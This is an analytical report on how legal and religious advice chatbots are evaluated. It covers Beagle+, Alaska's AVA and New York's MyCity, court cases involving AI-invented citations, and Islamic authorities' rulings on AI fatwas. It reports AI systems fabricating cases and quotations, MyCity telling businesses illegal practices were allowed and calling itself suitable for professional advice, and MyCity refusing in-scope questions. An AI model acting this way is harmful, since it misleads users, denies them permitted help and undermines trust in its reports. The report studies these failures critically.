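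The last version still gave one very unsafe answer, and the other 41 were safe. With so few answers tested, the true rate of unsafe answers to such questions could be as high as 13%. The school says the chatbot was 99% accurate at launch, which is not a possible score on a 42-answer test. It also says accuracy was 90% in December 2023, a month after its lawyers rated 98% of the test answers safe. "Accuracy" and "safe" must therefore be different measures, and the school has explained only what it means by "safe".

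### Reading every conversation

The school's lawyers then read every conversation the public had with Beagle+. By February 2025 they had judged 99% of the conversations legally accurate, according to *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025). A webinar summary by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a Canadian research group, puts the number reviewed at over 5,300, which would leave about 50 that the lawyers did not judge accurate.

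The school says it fixed all of them. In roughly half the cases, the lawyers changed or added to the website's content, then asked the same question again and got an excellent answer. In the other half, they changed the model's instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court is involved when the user hasn't made it clear. The first kind of repair is possible only because the school writes the website's content itself. Repeating a question shows that the repair works for that wording, but the next user will word it differently.

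The developers found that an early version of the chatbot reinforced a common false belief in British Columbia that private car sales are always final, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. By April 2024, when a user said his $4,000 car had died after two days, the chatbot explained his options and linked to a page on used cars, as shown in a sample exchange in *Our AI chatbot just got a lot smarter* (2024).

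The 99% accuracy figure is encouraging, and it comes from lawyers reading real questions, which is rare. But the reviewers work for the school, and they cannot see facts that users left out of the conversation. The figure also dates from when Beagle+ ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It now runs on GPT-5.4, which is probably better, but the school does not seem to have published a new one.

The review process has also been changing. In August 2025 lawyers were still reading every conversation, but the school had begun to pilot automated assessment to reduce the manual work (*Beagle+ is generating attention*, 2025). By January 2026, a model scored conversations and flagged some for a small team equivalent to 0.4 of a full-time post, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary of a conference session, so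 some details may be wrong. If it is right, any error the model misses will now reach a lawyer only by chance, unless the team also reads a random sample of the conversations that the model passed. The speakers apparently recommended human audits of this kind.

### What user ratings measure

Users of Beagle+ can rate it with a thumbs up or down. The school reports that 79% found it helpful in 2024. Citizen Portal puts the figure at 82% overall by January 2026, and at about 90% in some 1,000 interactions after an upgrade to GPT-4.1. The school's website does not appear to confirm these later figures.

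It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 interactions users rated. If they rated all of them, the 90% has a margin of error of about two points either way. If they rated only one in ten, the margin is about six points, and much of the apparent gain over 82% could be due to chance. The school compares its 79% with a national survey in which 77% of people found legal professionals helpful, but people judging a lawyer may be looking back on a whole dispute, while chatbot users are judging a reply they have just received.

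Lawyers' reviews and user ratings of Beagle+ measure different things. In its first year, lawyers found about 1% of conversations inaccurate, while 21% of the people who gave a rating found it unhelpful. Unless inaccurate conversations were much more likely to be rated, most of the dissatisfied users had received accurate legal information. Some may have wanted a human adviser or a different answer. As with Fanar-Sadiq, positive ratings do not prove that the answers were correct either.

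GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, shows that user ratings can depend on more than accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, as judged by subject experts and automated tools, while 73% of surveyed users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so those percentages would represent 33 and 29 people. In a separate study, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers.

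Users also respond to a chatbot's tone. Beagle+ often begins by saying it is sorry, and one user called it a "kind & thoughtful soul". People who tested Alaska's chatbot for bereaved families asked its developers to remove the condolences.

### AVA and the cost of checking

AVA, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. It answers from the court's web pages and links to the ones it used. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users that AVA cannot advise them, predict the outcome of a case, review their documents or answer questions about other states' laws.

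Stacey Marz, the court's administrative director, had wanted AVA to listen to someone's situation and guide them through it, as the staff of the court's family law helpline do. But she also thought it had to be completely accurate, because people who act on a wrong or incomplete answer could seriously harm a family or an estate. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) describes how these two aims conflicted.

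In testing, AVA gave answers that went beyond its collection whichever model the developers used. When they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, reports that the team also had to deal with inaccurate inferences and inconsistent answers. To help fix these problems, staff turned the court's material into question-and-answer pairs by hand and vetted them before AVA could use them.

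The team wrote 91 test questions, most of which appear in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026). Many are specific to Alaska, such as who inherits stock in an Alaska Native corporation or whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit, and a general model is likely to answer these poorly. Other questions test the limits of the service, including "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." AVA is not meant to handle domestic violence, but simply replying that it only covers probate would be dangerous. The team was right to include that question, though it does not seem to have published AVA's answers.

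Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity. This took so long that they cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026). Some were questions AVA had got wrong, some were complicated, and some were basic ones that many users would ask.

A short list of questions can miss many errors. If AVA answered all 16 correctly, and they were a random sample of users' questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. With 91 correct answers, the same limit would be about 3%. Neither limit strictly applies, because the 16 questions are not a random sample. These questions are better suited to checking whether an old error has returned after a change of model.

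The project was supposed to take three months and took well over a year. The National Center for State Courts, which provided the initial funding, attributes the delay to due diligence (NCSC). Marz called the work "so very labor-intensive". The model itself is cheap to use. Under one set-up, 20 questions cost about 11 cents, so 10,000 would cost about $55.

The court released AVA in January 2026 with the more modest aim of explaining procedures and finding forms. Marz said the team was not confident a chatbot could match the human helpline. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. The public does not yet have an error rate for AVA.

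### MyCity

New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The following March, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY asked it ordinary questions about business and housing. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) explains that all three practices are illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords who turn away voucher holders. The journalists did not publish an error rate, so their tests don't show how common such serious errors were.

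Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online while staff worked on it, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city labelled it a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

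New York City later improved some of its chatbot's answers and appeared to restrict which questions it would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot refused questions it should have answered, including ones about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying that it knew only about city government. In one set of 48 questions within its scope, it failed to answer 23.

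Small changes in wording could also change the chatbot's answer. It gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". The auditors point out that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. They also asked the same question about a restaurant's rubbish twice and got a refusal, then a full answer. The city's own report for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent responses.

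The auditors and the city's technology office disagreed about what the user ratings meant. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively:

50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71%

50 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 2.3%

The office defended the chatbot with a figure of about 2.25%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The comptroller rightly rejected that reasoning. But 71% may be too high for users as a whole, since people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating.

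The office also claimed over 95% accuracy, but it had divided by the number of prompts it recorded with a response instead of the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. When they asked for evidence of testing, the office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

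New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that cutting it would save around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani's spokeswoman said that a member of his transition team had seen press reports about the problem.

### The three services compared

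| | Beagle+ | AVA | MyCity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everyday law in British Columbia | Probate in Alaska | Business rules, later city services too |
| Review before launch | Lawyers graded 42 questions over many versions | Staff checked 91 questions, later about 16 | One-page summary of a 2023 test |
| Monitoring | Lawyers read every conversation until at least August 2025 | Court keeps transcripts and may review them | Weekly reports and user ratings |
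| Known cost | Under $200 a month to run; about 0.4 of a post for review | About half a cent per question; staff time unpublished | Nearly $600,000 to build the foundations |

The time lawyers or court staff spent reading answers before the public saw them distinguishes the chatbots more clearly than scope does. Beagle+ covers far more law than AVA, and MyCity began with business rules alone, so a narrow scope does not explain the differences. Drawing on the experience of Beagle+ and AVA, Runyon advises other organisations to set aside at least 30% of one person's time for content and review, and 30% of another's for technical work.

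Reading every conversation is realistic only for a small service. Beagle+ had about 15,000 conversations in its first two years, or roughly 20 a day. GOV.UK Chat received 23,838 questions in its first public pilot, and staff manually scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, under 5% of the total. A random sample of that size can give a good estimate of the error rate, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

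The comparison is also uneven, because journalists and auditors searched for MyCity's mistakes while the school assessed its own chatbot. Beagle+ is very probably the better service, but nobody seems to have published a test designed to make it fail. Such a test would likely find some errors that a lawyer reading ordinary conversations would not see.

### Users and harms missing from the records

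Most users don't rate the chatbot. If 100 people use it, ten rate it and eight of those approve, the published approval rate is 80%, but anywhere from 8% to 98% of all users could have been satisfied. Short conversations are just as hard to interpret, because a tenant who closes the window after one reply may have found her answer or given up.

Harm from wrong legal advice usually happens after the conversation ends, so the chatbot's logs don't record it. If a café owner kept his staff's tips because MyCity told him he could, the log would contain only his question and a confident answer. The waiters, who had never used the chatbot, would lose the money. A labour agency might eventually receive a complaint, but it probably wouldn't mention the chatbot.

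Service records also don't show how the same people would have managed without the chatbot. Some would have phoned a helpline and got better help, and others would have asked a general chatbot or missed a deadline. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. That comparison is useful, but it covers only the answers, not what happened to the people who received them.

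Alaska's courts are unusually well placed to test whether AVA helps people file correctly. They could show AVA to a random half of the visitors to their probate pages and only the pages to the rest. With visitors' consent, they could then compare how many people in each group filed the right forms and how many filings the clerks had to send back.

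## Court records of false citations

If a user files a chatbot's answer in court, an opponent or a judge may check it. A judge who finds an invented or misquoted source often describes the error in a public decision. These decisions are probably the best record of people acting on false legal information from AI, since a chatbot's logs don't show what users do after the conversation. However, the decisions include only errors that reached a court and that somebody noticed.

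### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and produced what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the fine punished their refusal to correct the record as well as the original error.

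The copies could not confirm anything, since a model that invents a case can just as easily invent its text. Charlotin lists earlier decisions of this kind from Brazil, Australia and Maine, but *Mata* became the standard warning. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that US appeals courts have recently begun quoting Castel's remark that a fake opinion is not existing law.

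### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Each entry gives the type of party, the tool, the outcome, any fine and the categories of error, which are mainly fabricated sources, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

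The database had 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026, 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November. Robert (2026) gives the last figure in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* and reports that the quarterly numbers have begun to fall. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

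That may be right, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding decisions. Charlotin added 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, at least 33 of those cases were from earlier quarters, because the fourth quarter has only 117. The figures for recent quarters will therefore keep rising for a while.

### Why the count is not an error rate

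Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of about 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, or one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. The comparison helps counter the impression that fake citations are everywhere, and Charlotin himself told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". But it doesn't show how often AI makes errors, because the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief with citations, and the 955 include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Measuring the error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings.

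The numbers also depend on which courts are easy to search. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put Charlotin's US total at about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases, although Americans file the vast majority of lawsuits in state courts. The gap probably arises because state decisions are harder to find, rather than because lawyers in federal court are that much more careless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) notes that most American decisions come from state trial courts and never appear on Westlaw.

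Counts for Britain differ too. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The two counts cover different periods and places, and the Bureau's includes AI-written witness statements as well as false citations.

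A few entries may have nothing to do with AI. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri federal court refused to believe that wrong names, dates and citations were typing errors. It later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not an AI tool, had made them. The database still lists the case, with a note on the audit.

The count is an even weaker measure of harm. A warning over one wrong citation and an order that makes somebody lose their appeal each count as one entry, and harm that never reaches a court is not counted.

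### Who files them, and what is wrong with them

The most detailed breakdown is by Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data and analysed Charlotin's file on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many people in either group file AI-assisted documents, so these figures do not show that self-represented people make mistakes more often.

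Invented sources are the most common error on record. Among 50 of Charlotin's entries, dated 4 to 18 November 2025, 41 involved an invented source, usually a case. Twenty-one involved a misrepresented source, 16 a false quotation and two a repealed or overturned rule. Many entries had more than one kind of error. Nine had no invented source, so checking only that the sources existed would not have revealed their errors.

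Misrepresented sources are harder to detect than invented ones, so their true share is probably higher, and it may be growing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

### Which tools appear

Courts seldom find out which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill's count for the 587 US entries involving lawyers is as follows.

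| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" (no tool named) | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| ChatGPT or a GPT model | about 57 |
| A product sold to lawyers | about 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

Only 117 entries name a tool, and some name several. Between a quarter and a third of those 117 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis, so fake citations do not come only from ordinary chatbots. The table can't be used to compare the products because it doesn't show how often lawyers use each one. Lawyers may also be readier to admit to using a respected legal product than a free chatbot. A named tool may not have caused the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit case, the lawyer listed two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine where the errors had come from.

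### *United States v. Farris* and CoCounsel

One decision that identifies the AI tool is *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs written with CoCounsel, the AI assistant on Westlaw. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky and was appealing against a longer sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel and generate a draft of the first brief. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours. He followed the same process for the reply brief.

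The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier cases. The court in *Washington* had upheld a sentence increase like the one Farris received, but Howe's brief stated that the court had reversed it. In *Anthony*, the court had removed the increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants in the crime, which was irrelevant to Farris. The brief also quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded doing so.

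Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to check the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

It is unclear from the opinion whether CoCounsel found these authorities by searching Westlaw or wrote about them from the model's memory. Either way, access to a trusted collection did not prevent the errors. A program that compared each quotation with the text of the cited source, as Fanar does for verses of the Qur'an, would have flagged all three quotations. It would not have caught the reversed outcome of *Washington*, because the brief stated it without quoting the case. The judges cited the Stanford and Yale audit of commercial tools and warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the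 tool.

### Lawyers who misunderstood their source

In another 2026 case, a lawyer wrongly thought she was using a checked collection. The insurer State Farm was defending a claim by Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, a postal worker whose house in Carson, California, had burned. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Meni-Siliga's lawyers found nonexistent cases, quotations and holdings in motions filed by State Farm's outside law firm. Jacquelene Robinson, one of the firm's lawyers, confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, as well as some wrong case names and false quotations.

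Robinson had used Irys, a legal AI tool. She told the court she had wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself. Her lead counsel wrote that he had not known about the AI. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026). Robinson's explanation may be self-serving, but it is quite believable. Answers from a general model and from a legal database can look identical on screen, and a legal product gives users more reason to assume that somebody has already checked them.

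AI answers in web search can mislead in a similar way. In autumn 2026 an English crown prosecutor relied in the High Court on an invented case. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the Guardian understood the reference had come from an AI response to an internet search. People using a search engine expect pages that exist, and may not realise that a model wrote the text at the top.

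### Penalties and the duty to verify

American courts have mostly applied rules that predate AI. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Under *Farris*, a lawyer cannot pass this duty to office staff. The American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, but the amount of checking it expects depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill's summaries of the orders suggest that how lawyers behave after someone points out a false citation can affect the penalty.

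| Case | What the lawyer did about the error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Did not alert the court, then blamed an intern | Suspended for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they had supported | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
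| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Admitted it when the court asked | Removed, unpaid and referred for discipline |

The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both wrote that more candour might have led to lighter sanctions. Most penalties are milder than in these well-known cases. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. Where an entry gives a dollar amount, the median is $3,000, including awards of costs. Courts are even more lenient with people who have no lawyer. Of the 50 entries from November 2025, 24 involved self-represented people. Ten of them received a warning, and only one had to pay anything ($100).

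False citations may harm the client more than the lawyer. Fortune (2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in April 2026 because of false citations, so the client lost the appeal through the lawyer's conduct. But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

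Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in 2026 (No. SC2026-0673) to require that cited authorities "exist" and are "accurately cited". Those words clearly cover an invented case, but judges will have to decide whether they also cover a real case that does not support the argument. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers throughout the circuit to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. Clio also thinks new rules are probably unnecessary, since the existing ones already apply to a typist's mistakes. That is a fair point about lawyers, but a person without a lawyer may never have heard of the existing rules, and she would at least learn from a certificate on the court's form that she has to check her citations.

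Legal publishers have also had to respond, because a judge who condemns a fake case usually names it, and the name then enters their databases in a genuine decision. Westlaw and Lexis put a notice at the top of such decisions. A lawyer who opens the page can see the notice, but a retrieval system that splits judgments into passages could pick up the paragraph with the fake name without the notice. An operator could prevent this by storing the warning in a field attached to every passage, much as DeepKnown stores expiry dates.

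### Chatbots that advise the public

Courts imposed every sanction described above on lawyers, their firms or the people who filed the documents, not on the companies that made the tools. For the public, the closest thing to a rule against such companies is the ban on practising law without a licence. An Arizona court considered that ban in a mortgage dispute, in a decision excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A business had sold AI-written court filings to the public. The court noted that Arizona does not prohibit using AI to prepare filings, but does prohibit unlicensed people and entities from providing legal services. Earlier decisions had counted preparing documents as a legal service, even choosing and filling in a blank form.

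On that reading, a website that sold the tenant an AI-written claim for her deposit could be breaking the law in Arizona, even if the claim was good. The rule is harder to apply to a general chatbot that writes the same claim at her request. A court would have to decide whether the developer prepared the document or only supplied the tool she used to prepare it. An operator can also point to a disclaimer, as New York City did with MyCity, but a disclaimer mainly protects the operator. If her claim fails, the tenant has no lawyer to report or sue.

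Using a chatbot can harm a case even when the answers are right. A judge in Manhattan ruled that a defendant who used a general chatbot to help prepare his case had given up attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. According to Fortune, prosecutors could then demand to see what such a defendant had typed into the chatbot.

### Whether human checking is enough

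Many lawyers, publishers and judges say that a person must check AI output. The court records support them in one sense, because a person eventually caught every error in Charlotin's database, usually by looking up a case or reading it. But the database includes only detected errors, and the same records show that the people responsible for checking often did it badly or not at all.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, in Delaware, is the hardest case to blame on uninformed carelessness. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI committee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to condense arguments, then had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations. The brief still contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. When the opponents complained, he filed a correction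 that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the judge fined him $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its safeguards.

Several people can each assume that somebody else has checked. Suppose that a drafter, a citation checker and the lawyer who signs would each catch 80% of false citations. If they work independently, the share that gets past all three is

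0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or under 1%. If the second and third rely on the first, it is 20%. In a 2025 case, one firm's AI-generated outline passed to a second firm, K&L Gates, and apparently nobody at either firm checked it before filing. After the judge queried two nonexistent authorities, the revised brief contained considerably more invented material (techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research*). Lawyers for an American campaign group against pornography made the same mistake in 2026. Their corrected brief also had more fake cases, according to Masnick (2026). In the Alabama appeal, the lawyer promised not to repeat the error and cited nonexistent cases in the very next sentence, as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes.

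Even a careful reading of every cited case would not catch every problem. As Hicks points out, checking whether a case has been overturned requires a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, and the established ones require paid subscriptions. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice a concession the client did not need to make.

In court, the opponent often finds the false citations, as in *Mata* and the State Farm case. This safeguard fails when the opponent cannot check them. A federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 for three fake cases and noted that the other side had no lawyer who could have spotted them, so the court had to investigate the citations itself. The safeguard can also fail when both sides rely on AI, as in a Mississippi case described in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026). Judges can miss fake citations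 too. In Georgia, a trial judge sided with a party whose cited cases were apparently fake, and the mistake stood until an appeals court threw out the order (Belanger, 2025, *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*).

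## What religious authorities have decided

Courts hold a lawyer responsible for every citation in a brief, even when AI wrote it. Many religious authorities likewise want a qualified person to take responsibility for a ruling. Their decisions about AI show what they require of an adviser, but offer little evidence of how often chatbots are wrong, because they rest mainly on scripture, legal tradition and unquantified experience.

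### Dar Al-Ifta's ruling

Dar Al-Ifta, the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas, has ruled that Islamic law does not permit relying on AI for a fatwa. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* answers someone who often turned to AI apps for religious rulings and asked whether this was allowed. According to the Arabic original, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, issued the ruling on 22 September 2025.

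The ruling accepts AI in principle, as a tool whose lawfulness depends on the purpose it serves. The main question is therefore whether an AI app can do a mufti's job. The ruling takes its list of qualifications from the medieval scholar Ibn al-Salah. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, trustworthy, of sound mind, vigilant, well behaved in private as well as in public, and capable of deriving rulings. Nobody can rely on a person who lacks these qualities, however learned. The list covers character and standing as well as knowledge and skill.

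Dar Al-Ifta also says that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that the apps follow no sound method and cannot assess the information they start from. It supports these claims only by saying that "experience has shown" this. It does not distinguish a general chatbot from a system restricted to a verified collection. Some of its criticisms would not apply to Fanar-Sadiq, whose developers state that it issues no binding fatwas, because it names its sources.

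The argument about circumstances is harder for any retrieval system to address. Some rulings depend on custom, and Dar Al-Ifta quotes the jurist al-Qarafi, who held that applying such a ruling after the custom has changed shows ignorance of the religion. Suppose an old fatwa bases the support a husband owes his wife on what local families spent at the time. The amount may be far too low today, but no later document repeals the fatwa, so a filter like DeepKnown's, which removes rules with a recorded expiry, would not remove it.

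In the undated article *Resolving Family Issues*, ‘Ayyad writes that AI can help people in many ways short of giving a ruling. They can use it to find authentic sources, learn basic concepts, explore different scholarly opinions, get past language barriers and word a question before they take it to a scholar. The car buyer could therefore ask a chatbot what riba means and what the schools hold about selling on credit, but he should then take the contract itself to a mufti.

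The article focuses mainly on the family. A husband might ask whether something he shouted during a quarrel has ended his marriage. If a chatbot tells him the divorce is effective, it could break up a family that a scholar would have tried to reconcile. The chatbot also has only his side of the story. ‘Ayyad observes that a question that seems to need a ruling may need mediation first, and no test of answers to isolated questions would measure that.

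Dar Al-Ifta has separately ruled against using AI to interpret the Qur'an. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*, the ruling forbids relying on AI "independently or entirely", which seems to leave room for using it alongside a scholar's commentary.

### An official chatbot in Indonesia

Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's two leading Muslim organisations, launched its own chatbot, ChatHPT, in Surabaya in early November 2026 to give young people easier access to its religious decisions (Anwar, 2026, *Muhammadiyah Luncurkan Chat HPT, Generasi Muda Bisa Akses Putusan Tarjih*). The chatbot answers questions about Islam by referring to Muhammadiyah's official documents (Sumiyati, 2026, *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT, Chatbot AI yang Bisa Jawab Pertanyaan*). HPT presumably stands for Himpunan Putusan Tarjih, the collected decisions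 of the council that issues Muhammadiyah's fatwas.

According to Sumiyati's headline, ChatHPT's answers are based on official fatwas. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) warns that nobody should treat the answers as official fatwas. Both can be true. If the car buyer asks about his loan, ChatHPT might find a genuine decision on bank interest. But a language model would still be applying that decision to his dealer's finance plan, and the council has never seen his contract.

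Users may not distinguish the two, especially when the service carries the name of the organisation whose rulings they follow. A warning would therefore be most useful beside each answer, along with the text of the decision so that readers can check the answer against it. It would also help to know what ChatHPT does when the documents do not cover a question, because the authority behind an answer can easily change. One Indonesian chatbot, for example, turns to hadith when it finds no relevant fatwa.

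Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's other leading Muslim organisation, ruled at a national conference that taking a fatwa from AI is forbidden. The ruling need not conflict with ChatHPT, as long as users actually treat its answers as a guide to existing decisions.

Indonesia's religious affairs ministry takes a similar position. Its director of Islamic information, Muchlis M. Hanafi, told graduates of an Islamic boarding school in June 2026 that AI can find a verse, a hadith or a scholar's opinion in seconds. But he said it has no teacher, no moral responsibility and no sanad, the chain of teachers through which a scholar received his learning (Republika's *Kemenag* (2026)). A week later he told Republika that AI appeals to young people because it is fast and always available, and that they should use it as an aid, not as their main reference. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli,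 2026), a post on the newspaper's readers' blog, reports his view that questions needing a ruling should go to scholars and authorised institutions. These remarks are advice to the public and do not regulate chatbots.

The Indonesian Ulema Council gave a similar warning in late July 2026, when it launched what it called a digital jihad against the dangers of learning religion from AI without a teacher, according to *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026). A chain of teachers serves partly as quality control, since each teacher judges whether the student has understood. But it also gives the student a standing that an examination cannot, so a model could pass every test the teachers set and still lack that standing.

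### A proposal for Malaysian pilgrims

The most detailed design comes from an academic paper, *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management* (Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas, 2026), which proposes an assistant for Malaysians on the pilgrimage to Mecca. Pilgrims often need an answer quickly, and a mistake can invalidate a rite or require a compensatory sacrifice. For example, a woman whose period starts before she has circled the Kaaba has to know what to do before her group leaves the city.

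A simple search for a fatwa is risky in Malaysia because each state has its own fatwa committee. A fatwa binds Muslims in that state only after the ruler consents and the state publishes it in its gazette. National resolutions, including those on the Hajj, are advisory unless a state adopts them, and where a state's position differs from the national one, the state's prevails. An assistant that gave a pilgrim from Johor a ruling gazetted in Selangor could quote it accurately and still mislead her about whether it binds her.

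The proposed assistant would search only authenticated Malaysian fatwas, Hajj resolutions and scriptural evidence. It would filter them by authority, quote the original text before summarising it, and tag the ruling to show whether it is binding, where and since when. If its confidence was low, it would refer the question to an accredited mufti. It would log every exchange for review.

The tags are a good idea because they give the pilgrim information that a bare citation leaves out. But they depend on records that are often poor. Ab Razak and colleagues note that the states label and publish their fatwas inconsistently, so the assistant could still retrieve an outdated text.

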